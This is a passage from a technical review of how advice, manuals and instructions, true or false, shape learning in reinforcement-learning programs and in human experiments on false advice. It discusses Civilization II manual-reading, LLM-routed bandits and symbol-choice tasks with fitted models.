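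Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice raised the learner's reward at whatever stage of training it arrived, and that later pieces of advice raised it again. The gain from late advice is a little surprising, because a learner with a lot of experience should have little use for a prior. Presumably this one still hadn't learned what the advice described. Torrey, Walker and colleagues used a program that turned what it had learned on one task into advice for a related one, and could refine or discard that advice as evidence came in. Both designs treat advice as a prior, but Maclin and Shavlik's gains came from good advice, so they don't show how long bad advice would influence a learner.

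### A player that read the manual

These learners needed advice in a form a program could run. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) gave a program the official manual of *Civilization II*, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and fight. The manual has 2,083 sentences of ordinary English, and nobody told the program what any of them meant.

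At each step of the game, the program ran 500 short simulations of what might follow. After each one, it adjusted a neural network according to how its score compared with its opponent's. For each possible action, the network picked the sentence it rated most relevant and sorted its words into descriptions of actions, descriptions of situations, and background. It then combined the words with facts about the game to estimate the action's value. All the network's weights started at zero, so the program had to learn from the score that "city" and "build" matter when a unit is on grassland.

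The opponent was the game's own built-in player:

| Player | Wins within 100 steps | Wins in full-length games |
|---|---|---|
| With the manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| With the manual's words shuffled | 40.3% | Not reported |
| Similar network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Simpler player, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |

The win rate doubled when the program had the manual, but the second row suggests that only about half of that gain came from the manual's content. Shuffling the manual's words left the program with a network of the same size but no coherent sentences to read, and it still won 14 percentage points more often than the player without text. Only the other 13 points can be credited to the content. When Branavan and colleagues supplied random portions of the manual, the win rate rose roughly in proportion to the amount of text.

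Branavan and colleagues did not test a manual with bad advice in it; their shuffled manual was meaningless rather than false. They also mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to see whether the program could pick out the relevant ones. It picked a sentence from the manual 72% of the time, and 94% of the time in the first 25 steps.

Bad advice might not have done this program much harm. Only the score determined whether a match between a sentence and the program's situation counted for or against an action. If the manual had recommended building cities in deserts, the program could have learned to count a match with that sentence against building. The text served more as a list of distinctions worth noticing than as a belief about which actions are good. In Russo and Van Roy's terms, it supplied more hard knowledge than soft.

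Because every weight started at zero, the manual could not help the program in its first simulations. It could only make learning faster. The learning curves suggest that it did, since over a small number of simulations the score rose far more quickly with the manual than without it. But the curves compare the manual with no text, not with shuffled text, so part of the speed may come from the larger network. The same caveat applies to the higher win rate in full-length games.

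The manual was useful mainly at the start of a game. A player that lost access to it after 50 steps still won 53.3% of the time. Branavan and colleagues' explanation is that the manual was written for first-time players and included little about the later game. This is simpler than supposing that the manual acted as a prior whose influence faded as the player gained experience.

### Choosing a tip for each stage

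If different sentences are useful at different times, an agent may do better by learning when to use each one. Zhang and colleagues designed their system, HRLLI, to do this. It splits a document into sentences and learns two policies, a selector and an executor. Every ten steps, the selector picks the sentence that seems to fit the current situation, and the executor uses it as guidance for the next ten steps. The selector learns from a prediction of the reward earned over those ten steps, plus a small bonus when the sentence and the situations that follow have similar internal representations.

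Zhang and colleagues tested HRLLI on Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which a document explains how to complete the task. With two monsters and simple language, HRLLI won 60% of games, while Reader, an earlier system that processes the whole document at once, won 50%. With freer language and the sentences in random order, HRLLI won 29% and Reader won 24%. Both systems won 99% of games in the easiest setting. With one monster, the gaps between them were often smaller than the variation between runs.

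The system performed about equally well when it kept each sentence for anywhere from 5 to 20 steps. It did noticeably worse when it changed the sentence at every step, and slightly worse when it kept the same one for 40 steps. HRLLI's lead may not come entirely from choosing sentences, because it also uses its reward predictions to train the executor, and its win rate dropped considerably without them.

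Zhang and colleagues compared different ways of reading the document. They didn't test an agent that played without the document or with a false one, and they report only final win rates. The game is also poorly suited to studying instructions as prior knowledge. Its instructions change from one game to the next, so an agent can't replace reading with what it remembers from earlier games. A low win rate therefore reflects how well the agent uses the document more than how many trials good text can save.

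### An instruction that selects a convention

Text can also matter when several ways of acting are equally good. For example, it makes little difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used instructions to make such choices. Their method, instructRL, turns an instruction into a policy and uses the penalty described earlier, or a close variant, to draw the learner towards that policy.

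The simpler test is a game with five balls, each worth +1 or −1. One player, Alice, sees the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. The other, Bob, can't see them and either takes a ball or ends the game. After Bob takes a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1. The natural convention is that Bob takes the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number. But any other shared code earns just as much, and ordinary learning produced different, arbitrary codes in different runs.

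Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". At each turn, the program put the instruction and Alice's latest number into a prompt, and the language model GPT-J scored each of Bob's possible replies. The program converted these scores into probabilities, which became the instructed policy. Except for occasional random moves, Bob took the action with the highest sum of its learned value and 0.25 times the logarithm of its probability under the instructed policy.

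All ten runs ended in the natural convention. The language model couldn't have produced it alone, because it failed to work out when Bob should quit. Bob learned that part from the rewards.

A weak influence from the text is enough here because the two codes earn the same reward. The reward factors in the penalty formula cancel, so the choice between the codes depends only on the instructed probabilities. More experience doesn't help the agents choose, since neither code leads to better outcomes. Once Alice has settled on a code, Bob would also lose reward by switching to another. Text can therefore permanently affect what an agent learns without reducing its reward.

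The second test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have a limited supply of hints about colour and rank. Experienced players often agree that one kind of hint means "play this card" and the other means "keep it". Hu and Sadigh trained some agents with an instruction to treat colour hints as signals to play, and others with an instruction to treat rank hints that way. This time they used GPT-3.5 to classify each action as fitting the instruction or not, given the partner's last move.

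The agents came to rely mainly on the kind of hint in their instruction, but this did not improve their play. In the Q-learning version, they scored 23.8 and 23.9 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for an agent without an instruction. All of them started from an agent that already played well, so the experiment could not show whether instructions give a head start or speed up learning.

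The instruction had its effect by steering what the agent learned. Hu and Sadigh repeatedly halved the weight on the instructed policy during training, from 0.15 to below 0.01, and the agent kept the convention. When they biased the choices of an agent that had already finished training towards the instructed policy, the bias helped very little. That agent's score with a partner trained on the colour instruction rose from 21.86 to 22.04 at best, and its score with a copy of itself fell.

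Ten people then played with the agents. They averaged 18.7 points when they had read the agent's instruction, 7.8 when they had not, and 9.8 with the ordinary agent. The agents were trained in the same way in the first two cases, so the gain came from people knowing the instruction.

An instruction to adopt a convention becomes true once both players have learned it, so it can't really be false. The language model can still misread it, however. Hu and Sadigh simulated this by flipping GPT-3.5's answers at random, which tests whether agents tolerate a misread instruction but not whether they recover from bad advice. Agents trained with 10 to 15% of the answers wrong still played about as well with agents trained on the correct answers, but coordination between the two groups got steadily worse as the error rate rose further.

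### Priors from nearly right to upside down

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, varied how wrong the prior was, although the priors came from past results and not from text. ParetoBandit is a router, a program that decides which language model should answer each question. This is a bandit task in which features of the question help predict the payoff. The router chose between Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and a fourth model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Gemini averaged 0.932, Mistral 0.923 and Llama 0.793.

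The router can start from a record of earlier scores, and its operator chooses how many observations that record counts for (n₀ in the worked example). Taberner-Miller set this weight to 10, 100 and 1,000 and tried five records. Two came from representative sets of questions, one large and one smaller. Another came only from a general-knowledge benchmark, and a fourth only from a school mathematics benchmark. In the fifth, she swapped the scores of Gemini and Llama, so that the best model looked worst and vice versa. She ran each combination of weight and record 20 times on 1,824 questions.

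| Starting record | Median regret, weight 10 | Weight 100 | Weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large representative set | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Gemini and Llama swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

A router with no record had a median regret of 78.2. The smaller representative set did about as well as the large one. The one-subject records also beat no record at every weight. The general-knowledge record reduced regret to 58.3 at the highest weight, and the mathematics record reduced it to between 60.9 and 66.7. Only the swapped record increased regret, and the increase was larger at higher weights, as theory predicts.

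At its worst, the swapped record raised regret by 37%, which understates the damage. Taberner-Miller measured regret against a router that picks the best-scoring model for every question. Even a router that always used Gemini would have had a regret of about 57 by that standard. The router with no record exceeded that by about 21, and the one with the heavily weighted swapped record by about 50, more than twice as much.

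The test was also fairly gentle. The swapped record combines false praise of Llama with a false warning about Gemini. The warning was more dangerous, but Mistral is nearly as good as Gemini, so avoiding Gemini loses only about 0.01 per question on average. The same mistake would have done more harm if the gap between the best and second-best models had been larger.

ParetoBandit also has two protections that an ordinary learner lacks. First, it discounts old evidence. By Taberner-Miller's formula, after about 460 questions of steady use, new results outweigh even a record equivalent to 1,000 observations. Second, it raises its uncertainty about models it hasn't used for a while, which makes it try them again.

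Differences in tuning are another reason for caution about the finding that partial records always helped. Taberner-Miller separately tuned the router that had no record, and its exploration setting ended up five times as high as the others, which may explain some of its extra regret. The result for the mathematics record makes this more plausible. All three models do well on school mathematics, so the record contains almost no information about which is better, yet regret was still 15 to 22% lower with it. Taberner-Miller describes the test as a comparison of complete systems, not as one that isolates the effect of the prior.

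The clearest result is that a record helps early in a run. In a separate comparison, a router with a representative record worth 1,164 observations lost an average of 6.2 over the first 200 questions, compared with 16.2 for a router without a record and 16.0 for choosing at random. The router with the record lost about 0.03 per question throughout the run. It had almost nothing left to learn, so the prior mainly helped it at the start. Discounting then removes the prior's influence, and Taberner-Miller expects routers with and without a record to end up at about the same level. Records also made results much more consistent from run to run, even when the records were wrong.

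### Letting the evidence set the weight

Taberner-Miller has the operator set the weight, which requires judging in advance how good the record is. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) tried to have the algorithm learn the weight from outcomes. After each round, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) guesses the rewards the learner would have received from the options it did not choose. The learner adds these guesses to its data but gives each one only a fraction of the weight of a real outcome.

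A "gate" sets that fraction. Before the learner sees the reward for the option it did choose, the language model predicts that reward too. The algorithm squares the error and updates a running average, E, by taking 95% of the old average and 5% of the new squared error. The weight of each guess is then

weight = 0.3 × exp(−10 × E)

When the average error, E, is zero, a guess counts 0.3 times as much as a real outcome. This weight falls to about 0.16 at E = 0.06 and about 0.02 at E = 0.25. E starts at zero, so guesses get the most weight before any have been checked.

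In the main test, the learner recommended one of five news articles and earned 1 if the user had clicked on it. Regret after 100 rounds was 32 without the language model. A generic prompt, which asked what reward each unchosen option would have produced, raised it to 35. A prompt that asked how likely the user was to click on each article lowered it to 26. Both prompts used a constant weight of 0.1. With the better prompt and the gate, regret was 33, slightly worse than without the language model.

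Pershin and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt matters more than the weighting. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. They ran each condition once, so a difference of a few clicks could be luck. The prompts also differed in more than their wording, since the generic one included the results of recent rounds and the other included the titles of articles the user had read.

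Their explanation of the gate's failure doesn't fit their own formula. They report that the average error settled between 0.05 and 0.08 and that the gate then cut the language model's influence to almost nothing, with a weight below 0.02 by the end. But under the formula, errors of that size give a weight between 0.13 and 0.18. That is higher than the constant weight that worked better, so it remains unclear why the gate did badly.

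A gate of this kind is also less informative when rewards are rare, because a language model can then achieve a small error just by predicting low rewards. Only about 38% of rounds included an article that the user had clicked on. For a randomly chosen article, always predicting "no click" would give an average squared error of about 0.08. A small error is therefore weak evidence that the language model's predictions reflect the user's preferences.

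In a second task, the learner decided whether to eat mushrooms, with a reward of 5 for an edible one and a loss of 35 for a poisonous one. The language model's guesses swung between these extremes. Regret was 265 without the guesses, 295 with the generic prompt, and 365 when the prompt also described the mushrooms' features. Pershin and colleagues did not try a task-specific prompt here or test deliberately false text in either task.

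The better news prompt had reduced regret by 3 after 30 rounds and by 7 after 75, but the gap had narrowed to 6 by round 100. This is consistent with a quicker start and gives no sign of a higher final level of performance.

When guesses have a constant weight, their share of the learner's evidence about an option does not shrink over time if the learner keeps choosing that option at the same rate. Suppose each guess counts a tenth as much as a real outcome, and the learner chooses an option in 50 of 100 rounds. It then has 50 real outcomes and 50 guesses for that option, so guesses make up about 9% of its evidence. If it chooses the option only once, it has one real outcome and 99 guesses, and the guesses make up about 91%. If a language model wrongly rates an option as poor, the error therefore reinforces itself, because every round in which the learner avoids the option adds another guess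 against it. Pershin and colleagues describe schedules that shrink the weight over time, which would eventually limit the damage, but the runs they report used either a constant weight or the gate.

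## Experiments with people who were given true or false advice

Experimenters can't set how much weight people give to advice, so they infer it from people's choices. Most use false advice because it favours a different option from the one experience favours, so each choice shows which had more influence. If both favoured the same option, a good choice could come from either.

### A false statement about one symbol

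In the best-known version of this experiment, Doll and colleagues falsely told participants that one symbol had the highest, or the lowest, chance of a reward. Participants kept following the instruction even when their experience contradicted it. Doll returned to the task with Michael Frank and Kent Hutchison in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011), and again found that people relied too heavily on the instruction and learned less about the true reward rates.

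In the version that Tardiff and colleagues used, participants learn about six symbols, called A to F. During training, the symbols always appear in the same three pairs: A with B, C with D, and E with F. One symbol in each pair has a higher chance of reward, and participants have to find out which. Before training, each symbol appears alone for five seconds. When D appears, the screen also shows the message, "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." This advice is false, because C has a higher chance of reward than D. The EF pair has the same reward rates as the CD pair but comes with no advice, so it shows how well the same people learn without it.

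Training consists of 240 choices, 80 for each pair, with feedback after each choice. Participants then make 90 more choices without feedback, covering all 15 pairings of the six symbols.

Tardiff and colleagues recruited 126 people and excluded 23 who failed to reach a modest standard on the pairs without advice. The remaining 103 had all shown that they could learn from feedback, but they still chose the better symbol in the CD pair less than half the time. The study's regression implies that a typical participant chose C on about 36% of trials in the first quarter of training and about 49% in the last. In the EF pair, the better symbol's share rose from about 62% to 68%. People were learning that the advice was wrong, but after 80 trials with the CD pair they were still choosing the better symbol only about as often as chance.

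One line of false advice would have to act as a very strong prior to produce this result. Suppose C was rewarded 70% of the time and D 30%. Over 80 trials, a typical participant would have tried D about 45 times and C about 35 times, enough for a fairly accurate estimate of C. If the advice had set the starting estimate for D at 90%, it would have had to count for about 90 trials to keep the estimate for D as high as the one for C after the 80 trials. This calculation also treats every participant as average, but the group may have included some people who soon dropped the advice and others who never did.

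The preference for D persisted in the test without feedback. When participants chose between D and F, which had been rewarded equally often, the odds of choosing D were 4.86 to 1, a probability of about 83%. They were also worse at avoiding D than F when the alternative was a better symbol.

Participants had some reason to trust the statement, because it came from the experimenters, who could be expected to know the answer, and everyone received $20 however well they did. The instructions in *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2022) gave them more reason by telling them to work out "which of the other symbols" to select by trying them. Participants also had to identify the praised symbol in a comprehension check, and they reread the instructions until they got it right. Someone could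 reasonably conclude that the praised symbol was settled and only the others needed testing. Following the advice would then partly reflect an understanding of the rules and not only a belief about payoffs.

Frydecka and colleagues gave this task to 102 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 120 healthy people. The false instruction influenced both groups about equally at first, but the healthy group overcame it faster. An earlier, smaller study had found less bias in patients. The larger study shows that the initial influence of advice and the speed of unlearning it can vary separately.

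### Three models of why people persist

Tardiff and colleagues tried to identify the mechanism by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. Their basic model uses the updating rule given earlier, with a starting value Q of 0.5 for every symbol and separate learning rates for gains and losses. When D appears with an alternative, the chance of choosing the alternative is

P(alternative) = exp(Q_alt/β) / [exp(Q_alt/β) + exp(Q_D/β)]

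where a larger β makes choices more random. The basic model leaves out the advice altogether. Three other models add it in different ways.

The learning bias model distorts the learning rates whenever the person chooses D:

after a gain: new Q_D = Q_D + g × α_gain × (1 − Q_D)

after a loss: new Q_D = Q_D − (α_loss/l) × Q_D

Both g and l lie between 1 and 10, so gains from D count for more and losses for less.

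In the confidence threshold model, the person learns about D accurately but needs strong evidence to give it up. The person tracks an average payoff for D, μ, and the uncertainty around it, σ, measured as a standard deviation. The formula for choosing the alternative becomes

P(alternative) = exp(0.5/β) / [exp(0.5/β) + exp((μ + φσ)/β)]

The person favours D until its average is more than φ standard deviations below 0.5. Suppose D is rewarded 30% of the time and the person starts with no opinion about it (a Beta(1, 1) prior). The person then turns against D after about 7 typical trials if φ = 1, and after about 50 if φ = 3. The push towards D shrinks as the standard deviation σ shrinks, so the advice would eventually lose its influence, much as a prior does, if the person remembered everything. But old evidence decays in the model, so the person never becomes certain enough for the push to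 disappear.

The choice bias model replaces Q_D in the basic formula with Q_D + ρ, where ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The table compares the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how poorly a model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower values are better.

| Model | Influence of the advice over time | AIC, training | AIC, test |
|---|---|---|---|
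| No influence of advice | None | 27,706 | 10,129 |
| Learning bias | Lasts, because D's value stays too high | 27,626 | 9,756 |
| Confidence threshold | Fades, unless the person forgets old outcomes | 27,630 | 10,321 |
| Choice bias | Stays the same | 27,392 | 9,433 |

The choice bias model fitted best in both phases, but the evidence is stronger for the test than for training. In a further analysis, choice bias had a 65% probability of being the most common model among participants in training, compared with 34% for the confidence threshold model. It was almost certain to be the most common in the test.

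Doll's two studies had reached a different conclusion. Tardiff and colleagues report that in those studies the basic model without advice fitted the training data best overall, although the advice clearly affected people's choices, and the learning bias model fitted the test data best. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the choice bias model was new in 2018 and Doll's comparison did not include it. If Tardiff and colleagues had left it out, the learning bias model would have fitted their test data best too. The choice bias model might also have fitted Doll's data best if it had been included.

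This makes it risky to call the instruction a prior. A Bayesian learner could have used the experimenters' claim as one, but the models that best predict people's behaviour give the claim an influence that doesn't fade with experience. However, Tardiff and colleagues did not directly test how well a strong prior would predict that behaviour. In the two learning-rate models and the choice bias model, D starts with the same value as every other symbol, and the confidence threshold model adds the advice only at the moment of choice. None of these models lets the advice raise the starting estimate of D.

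Tardiff and colleagues also tested whether performance varied with a gene called COMT, which affects how quickly dopamine is broken down in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in holding rules in mind. The 15 people with two copies of one variant did worse on the instructed pair than the others. The difference disappeared when they grouped people with one or two copies together, as the 2011 study had. Using a score that combined COMT with another dopamine gene, they identified seven people who showed no improvement on the instructed pair and chose D over F every time in the test. Seven people chosen at random would be very unlikely to behave this way. But Tardiff and colleagues built the score after seeing results for the separate genes, and seven people are too few to support a general claim about genetics.

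They also applied a weak electric current over the prefrontal cortex during training. One direction of current delayed the early improvement on the instructed pair, but it had no effect over training as a whole or at test.

### Whether it matters who gives the advice

Advice from a stranger in the same position as the learner should carry less weight than a statement from the experimenter. Lourenco, Decker and colleagues varied the adviser in *Consider the Source* (2015). They analysed data from 45 people, 20 aged 12 to 17 and 25 aged 18 to 30, who chose between coloured treasure chests. The task was harder than Tardiff's, with four pairs to learn and two pieces of false advice. The chests in the easiest pair gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and those in the other three pairs 70% and 30%. An invented peer recommended the worse chest in one of these harder pairs, and an invented older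 adult did so in another.

In the test without feedback, Lourenco and colleagues measured how much more often people chose a recommended chest than an equally poor one that nobody had recommended. Averaged over both advisers, this bias was not distinguishable from zero. The older adult's recommendation shifted choices by about 8 percentage points, while the peer's had no detectable effect. Adolescents and adults responded alike.

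Advice also did less harm during training than in Tardiff's experiment. By the end of training, people chose the better chest more often than chance, and they did not do reliably worse on the pair the older adult had given false advice about than on the easiest pair.

Age may not explain the whole difference between the advisers. Both said they were sure, but the peer also admitted that the task was difficult at first, which may have made the peer seem less competent. The sample was also small. The study still shows that false advice doesn't produce a lasting bias of a fixed size in everyone who reads it. If people treat advice partly as a prior, they should weight it by what they know about the source, and these results fit that prediction.

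Biele and colleagues used advice from real people. Ten advisers played a card game with four decks, two equally good and two equally bad. Each then recommended a deck, knowing that part of their pay would depend on the recipient's earnings. Another 21 people each read one adviser's recommendation and then played 168 rounds in a brain scanner. Because the advisers had experience with the game and wanted to help, 16 of the 21 recipients got good advice.

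Recipients took the recommended deck in 41.5% of rounds and its identical counterpart in 21.5%, and the preference lasted to the end. This alone doesn't show that they learned badly, because preferring one of two identical decks doesn't lower their payoff, and experience gives them no reason to drop the preference. The same was true of the instructed conventions in Hu and Sadigh's ball game.

In the first half of the game, people given good advice chose the good decks more often than people given bad advice. By the second half, those given bad advice had nearly caught up, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with the advice acting as a prior, but only five people received bad advice.

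Unlike Tardiff and colleagues, Biele and colleagues fitted a model in which advice raises the starting estimate. They compared it with their constant-bonus model and with a combination of the two. The combination fitted best by AIC, but the bonus alone did about as well by a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily. Removing the bonus from the combination hurt the fit more than removing the raised starting estimate. Advice may therefore have both created a starting belief that experience revised and lastingly distorted how people valued outcomes.

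Biele and colleagues also thought the bonus might grow after good advice and shrink after bad advice, but models with a changing bonus did no better than models with a constant one. Brain scans gave some support for a bonus. Two regions near the centre of the brain, the septal area and the left caudate, responded more positively to both gains and losses when people had followed the advice. Participants chose when to follow it, so something else about those rounds could explain part of the difference.

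### What true advice does

False advice makes it easier to separate the effects of instruction from those of experience, but it gives a one-sided picture of what instructions do for people. Li, Delgado and Phelps (2010), in *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning*, told people the true probabilities of reward. This improved their performance and weakened the responses to outcomes in brain regions involved in learning from reward. A weaker response makes sense when the information is accurate, because someone who already knows the odds learns little from one more win or loss. If the stated odds were false, the same weakening would make people slower to correct the error.

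True instructions can also change expectations that experience has already formed. Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, showed people two images. One came with a mild electric shock about a third of the time, and the other never did. The images swapped roles three times. The experimenters told one group about each swap, while the other group had to discover it from the shocks. Atlas and colleagues measured how much each image made people sweat, a standard sign that they expected a shock.

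In the informed group, the response switched to the other image right after the announcement, before anyone was shocked under the new arrangement. Atlas and colleagues fitted a number for how completely the announcement swapped the two expectations, from 0 for no swap to 1 for a full swap. Fitting the group as a whole gave 0.94, while fitting each person separately gave a lower average of 0.69. In the uninformed group, each outcome moved the expectation only about 4% of the way towards what had just happened. These figures come from the 40 of 68 people who had clearly learned which image was dangerous before the first swap.

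The announcement that the images had swapped let people keep everything they had learned and apply it to the opposite image, which an ordinary prior can't do. If someone has seen an image 20 times and then receives a claim that counts as much as 10 trials, the old evidence should still dominate. An instruction to swap the images' labels can save as many trials as it would take to learn the new arrangement from the beginning.

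However, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats, did not switch with the announcement. In both groups, it followed the shocks people had received. Text can apparently change what a person expects while part of the brain continues to respond to past outcomes.

People may hold on to false advice because following advice helps them when it is true. Frank told Brown University (2011) that the bias in the symbol task might be a by-product of a system that tries to learn more efficiently. It makes sense to obey a high-voltage sign without testing it, because testing it could be fatal. In the laboratory, testing the advice carries almost no risk, so the same habit looks like a defect.

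### Rules that stop being true

Psychologists have long claimed that following rules makes people insensitive to changes in their situation. In a typical experiment, the experimenter tells one group that pressing a key quickly earns points, while the other group has to work this out. Partway through, slow presses start to earn points instead. If the instructed group then earns fewer points than the other, researchers conclude that the rule made people less sensitive to the change. Some clinicians have built on this idea, attributing depression and addiction partly to rigid rule-following.

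The evidence for the claim is thinner than its popularity suggests. For *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020) screened 1,464 records and found 21 studies that met their criteria. Twenty tested the general claim, and one tested whether the effect is larger in people with psychological problems. Many studies didn't report enough to calculate an effect size, so they used vote counting, which records only the direction of each result. They required an uninstructed comparison group for this count, which left only 11 eligible studies.

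These studies suggested insensitivity, since instructed groups were more likely to continue behaviour that had been rewarded before the change. But Kissi and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because none of the 11 studies had checked whether its uninstructed group was an adequate comparison. The single study on psychological problems was not eligible for the count, so this review provides no support for the clinical claim.

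An unsuitable comparison group could produce the effect without any rigidity. Suppose the instructed group presses quickly from the first trial and sees the rule confirmed 100 times before the change, while the other group tries various speeds and sees quick presses pay off only 40 times. If being told the rule counts for 10 trials, the instructed group has the equivalent of 110 trials to overcome and the uninstructed group has 40. Unequal experience accounts for 60 of the 70 trials of difference. If both groups had seen 100 confirmations, a prior worth 10 trials would have made little difference after the change, so a large gap would be evidence of a stronger influence.

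Seven of the nine studies that gave the relevant detail also changed the conditions without announcing it. The rule in these studies was true when people received it, so someone who keeps following it for a while after the change may simply be waiting for enough evidence that anything has changed. A person who always presses quickly also never sees what slow presses would earn, and this kind of selective experience can preserve other errors too.

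### What a lesson leaves out

Instruction can reduce exploration even when it is true. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a new toy with several hidden functions. An adult deliberately showed some of the children how to make it squeak. Other children saw the adult discover the squeak by accident, had their lesson interrupted, or were shown nothing. The children who had a complete lesson explored the toy less and found fewer of its other functions.

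The children's inference was sensible, even if the result looks like a drawback of teaching. A teacher who knows the toy would normally show everything interesting about it, so a child who is shown one function has reason to think there is only one. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to have one function or four, and expects a teacher to demonstrate just one of four only 10% of the time. After a lesson with one function, the child should be about 91% sure that the toy has no others. An accidental squeak doesn't support the same inference, because the adult wasn't trying to show what the toy could do. After an interrupted lesson, the child also has little evidence about what the adult would have shown next.

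The children therefore formed a false belief from a true demonstration, and that belief made them less likely to discover their mistake, as the false warnings did in the earlier examples. The experiment measured one short period of play, so it can't show how long the belief would have lasted if a child had taken the toy home.

### How long an experiment would need to run

The symbol task is also too short to show whether people would ever stop following false advice. Its training phase takes about 17 minutes, and people follow the advice through dozens of contrary outcomes in that time.

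Suppose C pays off 70% of the time and D 30%, and two people are indifferent between them after 80 trials. The first started with the strong prior from the earlier calculation, an estimate for D of 90% worth 90 trials. The second values D correctly but has a fixed bias of 0.4 toward choosing it. They make the same choices at this point, but after another 100 tries of D, the first person's estimate has fallen to about 53%, well below C, while the second still gives D a score of 0.7 and remains indifferent. Fitting models to the order of choices in a short experiment can give some evidence about which explanation is right, but a longer experiment would separate them directly.

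Experimenters could also tell participants after training that the statement about D was false. The effect of a choice bias should then end almost at once, much as expectations of a shock moved to the other image in Atlas's study. A preference left by a learning bias should fade only with new outcomes. The announcement would not be quite the same as removing the instruction, because participants might overcorrect and avoid D out of annoyance or suspicion. Larger payments for correct choices would help show how much of the persistence comes from people who have little reason to doubt the experimenter and nothing to gain from checking.

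## A direct comparison of people and a Bayesian program that both received advice

In the symbol task, everyone read the same false sentence from an experimenter. Outside the laboratory, advice more often comes from someone who has tried the task, and it is mostly right but incomplete. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied this kind of advice by giving the same messages to people and to a computer program as each learned ten unfamiliar video games. The program is a Bayesian learner that reads ordinary English, so its behaviour shows how an instruction affects a learner that does apply Bayes' rule to it.

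### The games and the players

The games are grids of coloured squares. The player moves a dark blue square with the arrow keys and in some games can also shoot, but has to find out what the other colours do. In one game, yellow squares kill the player, who wins by reaching the green ones. Each game has four levels, which players must finish in order.

Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people online, excluded two who had completed too few levels, and randomly assigned 40 to each of three conditions. One group learned only from experience. The second also read a message from an earlier human player, and the third read a message from the program. Each person played five of the ten games with up to 15 lives per game, though the main results use a limit of 10 lives.

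After each game, players wrote advice for someone who had not yet played it and earned a bonus that depended on how well their reader did. Readers could see the message throughout the game, with instructions to use it and a warning that it might contain mistakes. The program received the same messages as the human readers and played each game 20 times per condition, the same as the number of people per game.

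### How the program combines advice with experience

Each of the program's hypotheses, T, is a complete set of rules, written as a small program that specifies how each colour moves, what happens when two colours touch, which events earn points, and how the player wins or loses. The learner can therefore run a hypothesis as a game to predict the result of an action. Its prior, P(T), favours simple games. Under this prior, for instance, any two colours have a 25% chance of affecting each other, and removing a given colour has a 10% chance of counting towards a win or a loss.

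The learner then updates this prior on its experience, E, and the message, L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

To calculate P(E | T), the learner goes back to the moment before one of its actions, replays that action 20 times under the candidate rules T, and counts how often the event it observed happens again. If a red square moved left, and does so again in 5 of the 20 replays, that event has a probability of 25% under T. The learner then multiplies the probabilities of all the events it has seen.

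P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed T would write this message. To get it, the learner prompts a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with a description of the candidate rules and a request for advice to a future player, then takes the probability the model assigns to the exact words of the message. Someone who thinks yellow is deadly is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost!" than someone who thinks it is harmless.

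Even a game with five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ sets of rules, so the learner can't check them all. It keeps 20 candidate sets, repeatedly tries changing one rule in each, and tends to keep the changes that make the candidate more probable. It also replaces poor candidates with copies of better ones.

The message helps direct this search. The language model answers multiple-choice questions about it, such as what happens to the player when it touches orange, and these answers carry half the weight in choosing which rules the learner tries next. A learner that has read "yellow kills you" therefore considers that rule early.

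Colas and colleagues' formula for accepting a change compares only the probabilities of the old and new candidates. Standard versions of the method also correct for some changes being proposed more often than others. Without that correction, the message gets somewhat more influence than Bayes' rule would give it.

### Advice as evidence about the world

Here the weight given to advice depends on the message itself, whereas in the example of option D someone had to decide how many trials the developer's sentence was worth. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that green squares are deadly, then reads a warning to avoid green. If a speaker who believed green was deadly would be 1,000 times as likely to write those words as one who believed it was harmless, the odds that green is deadly rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, or a probability of about 99%. A vague message that either speaker might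 have written would hardly change the odds.

What a message omits can also be evidence. The prompt asks the language model to mention every important interaction, so a message that does not mention red should count slightly against rules under which red is deadly. The children who saw one function of a toy made a similar inference from what they were not shown.

Advice treated as evidence is still a prior in the sense used so far. Before the first move the learner has no experience, so the prior with which it starts to play is P(L | T) × P(T), scaled to add up to 1. The message remains one fixed factor in the formula while experience keeps adding new ones, so the message's influence should fade wherever the learner gets relevant experience.

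A mistaken prior belief can disappear very fast because most of the rules in these games leave little to chance. If green is deadly under a candidate's rules, the player dies in all 20 replays of touching it. Surviving one touch therefore lowers that candidate's probability to about zero, even if the learner had been 99% sure of it. The same correction took far longer with option D, where payoffs were random.

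But the learner has little reason to touch green. It plans its moves with the single most probable candidate, and a simulated death subtracts 100 points. It does give goals extra value when its 20 candidates predict different outcomes, but this bonus is always below 1, while a goal that helps to win the game is worth 10. One touch would disprove a false warning, but the planner steers the learner away from green.

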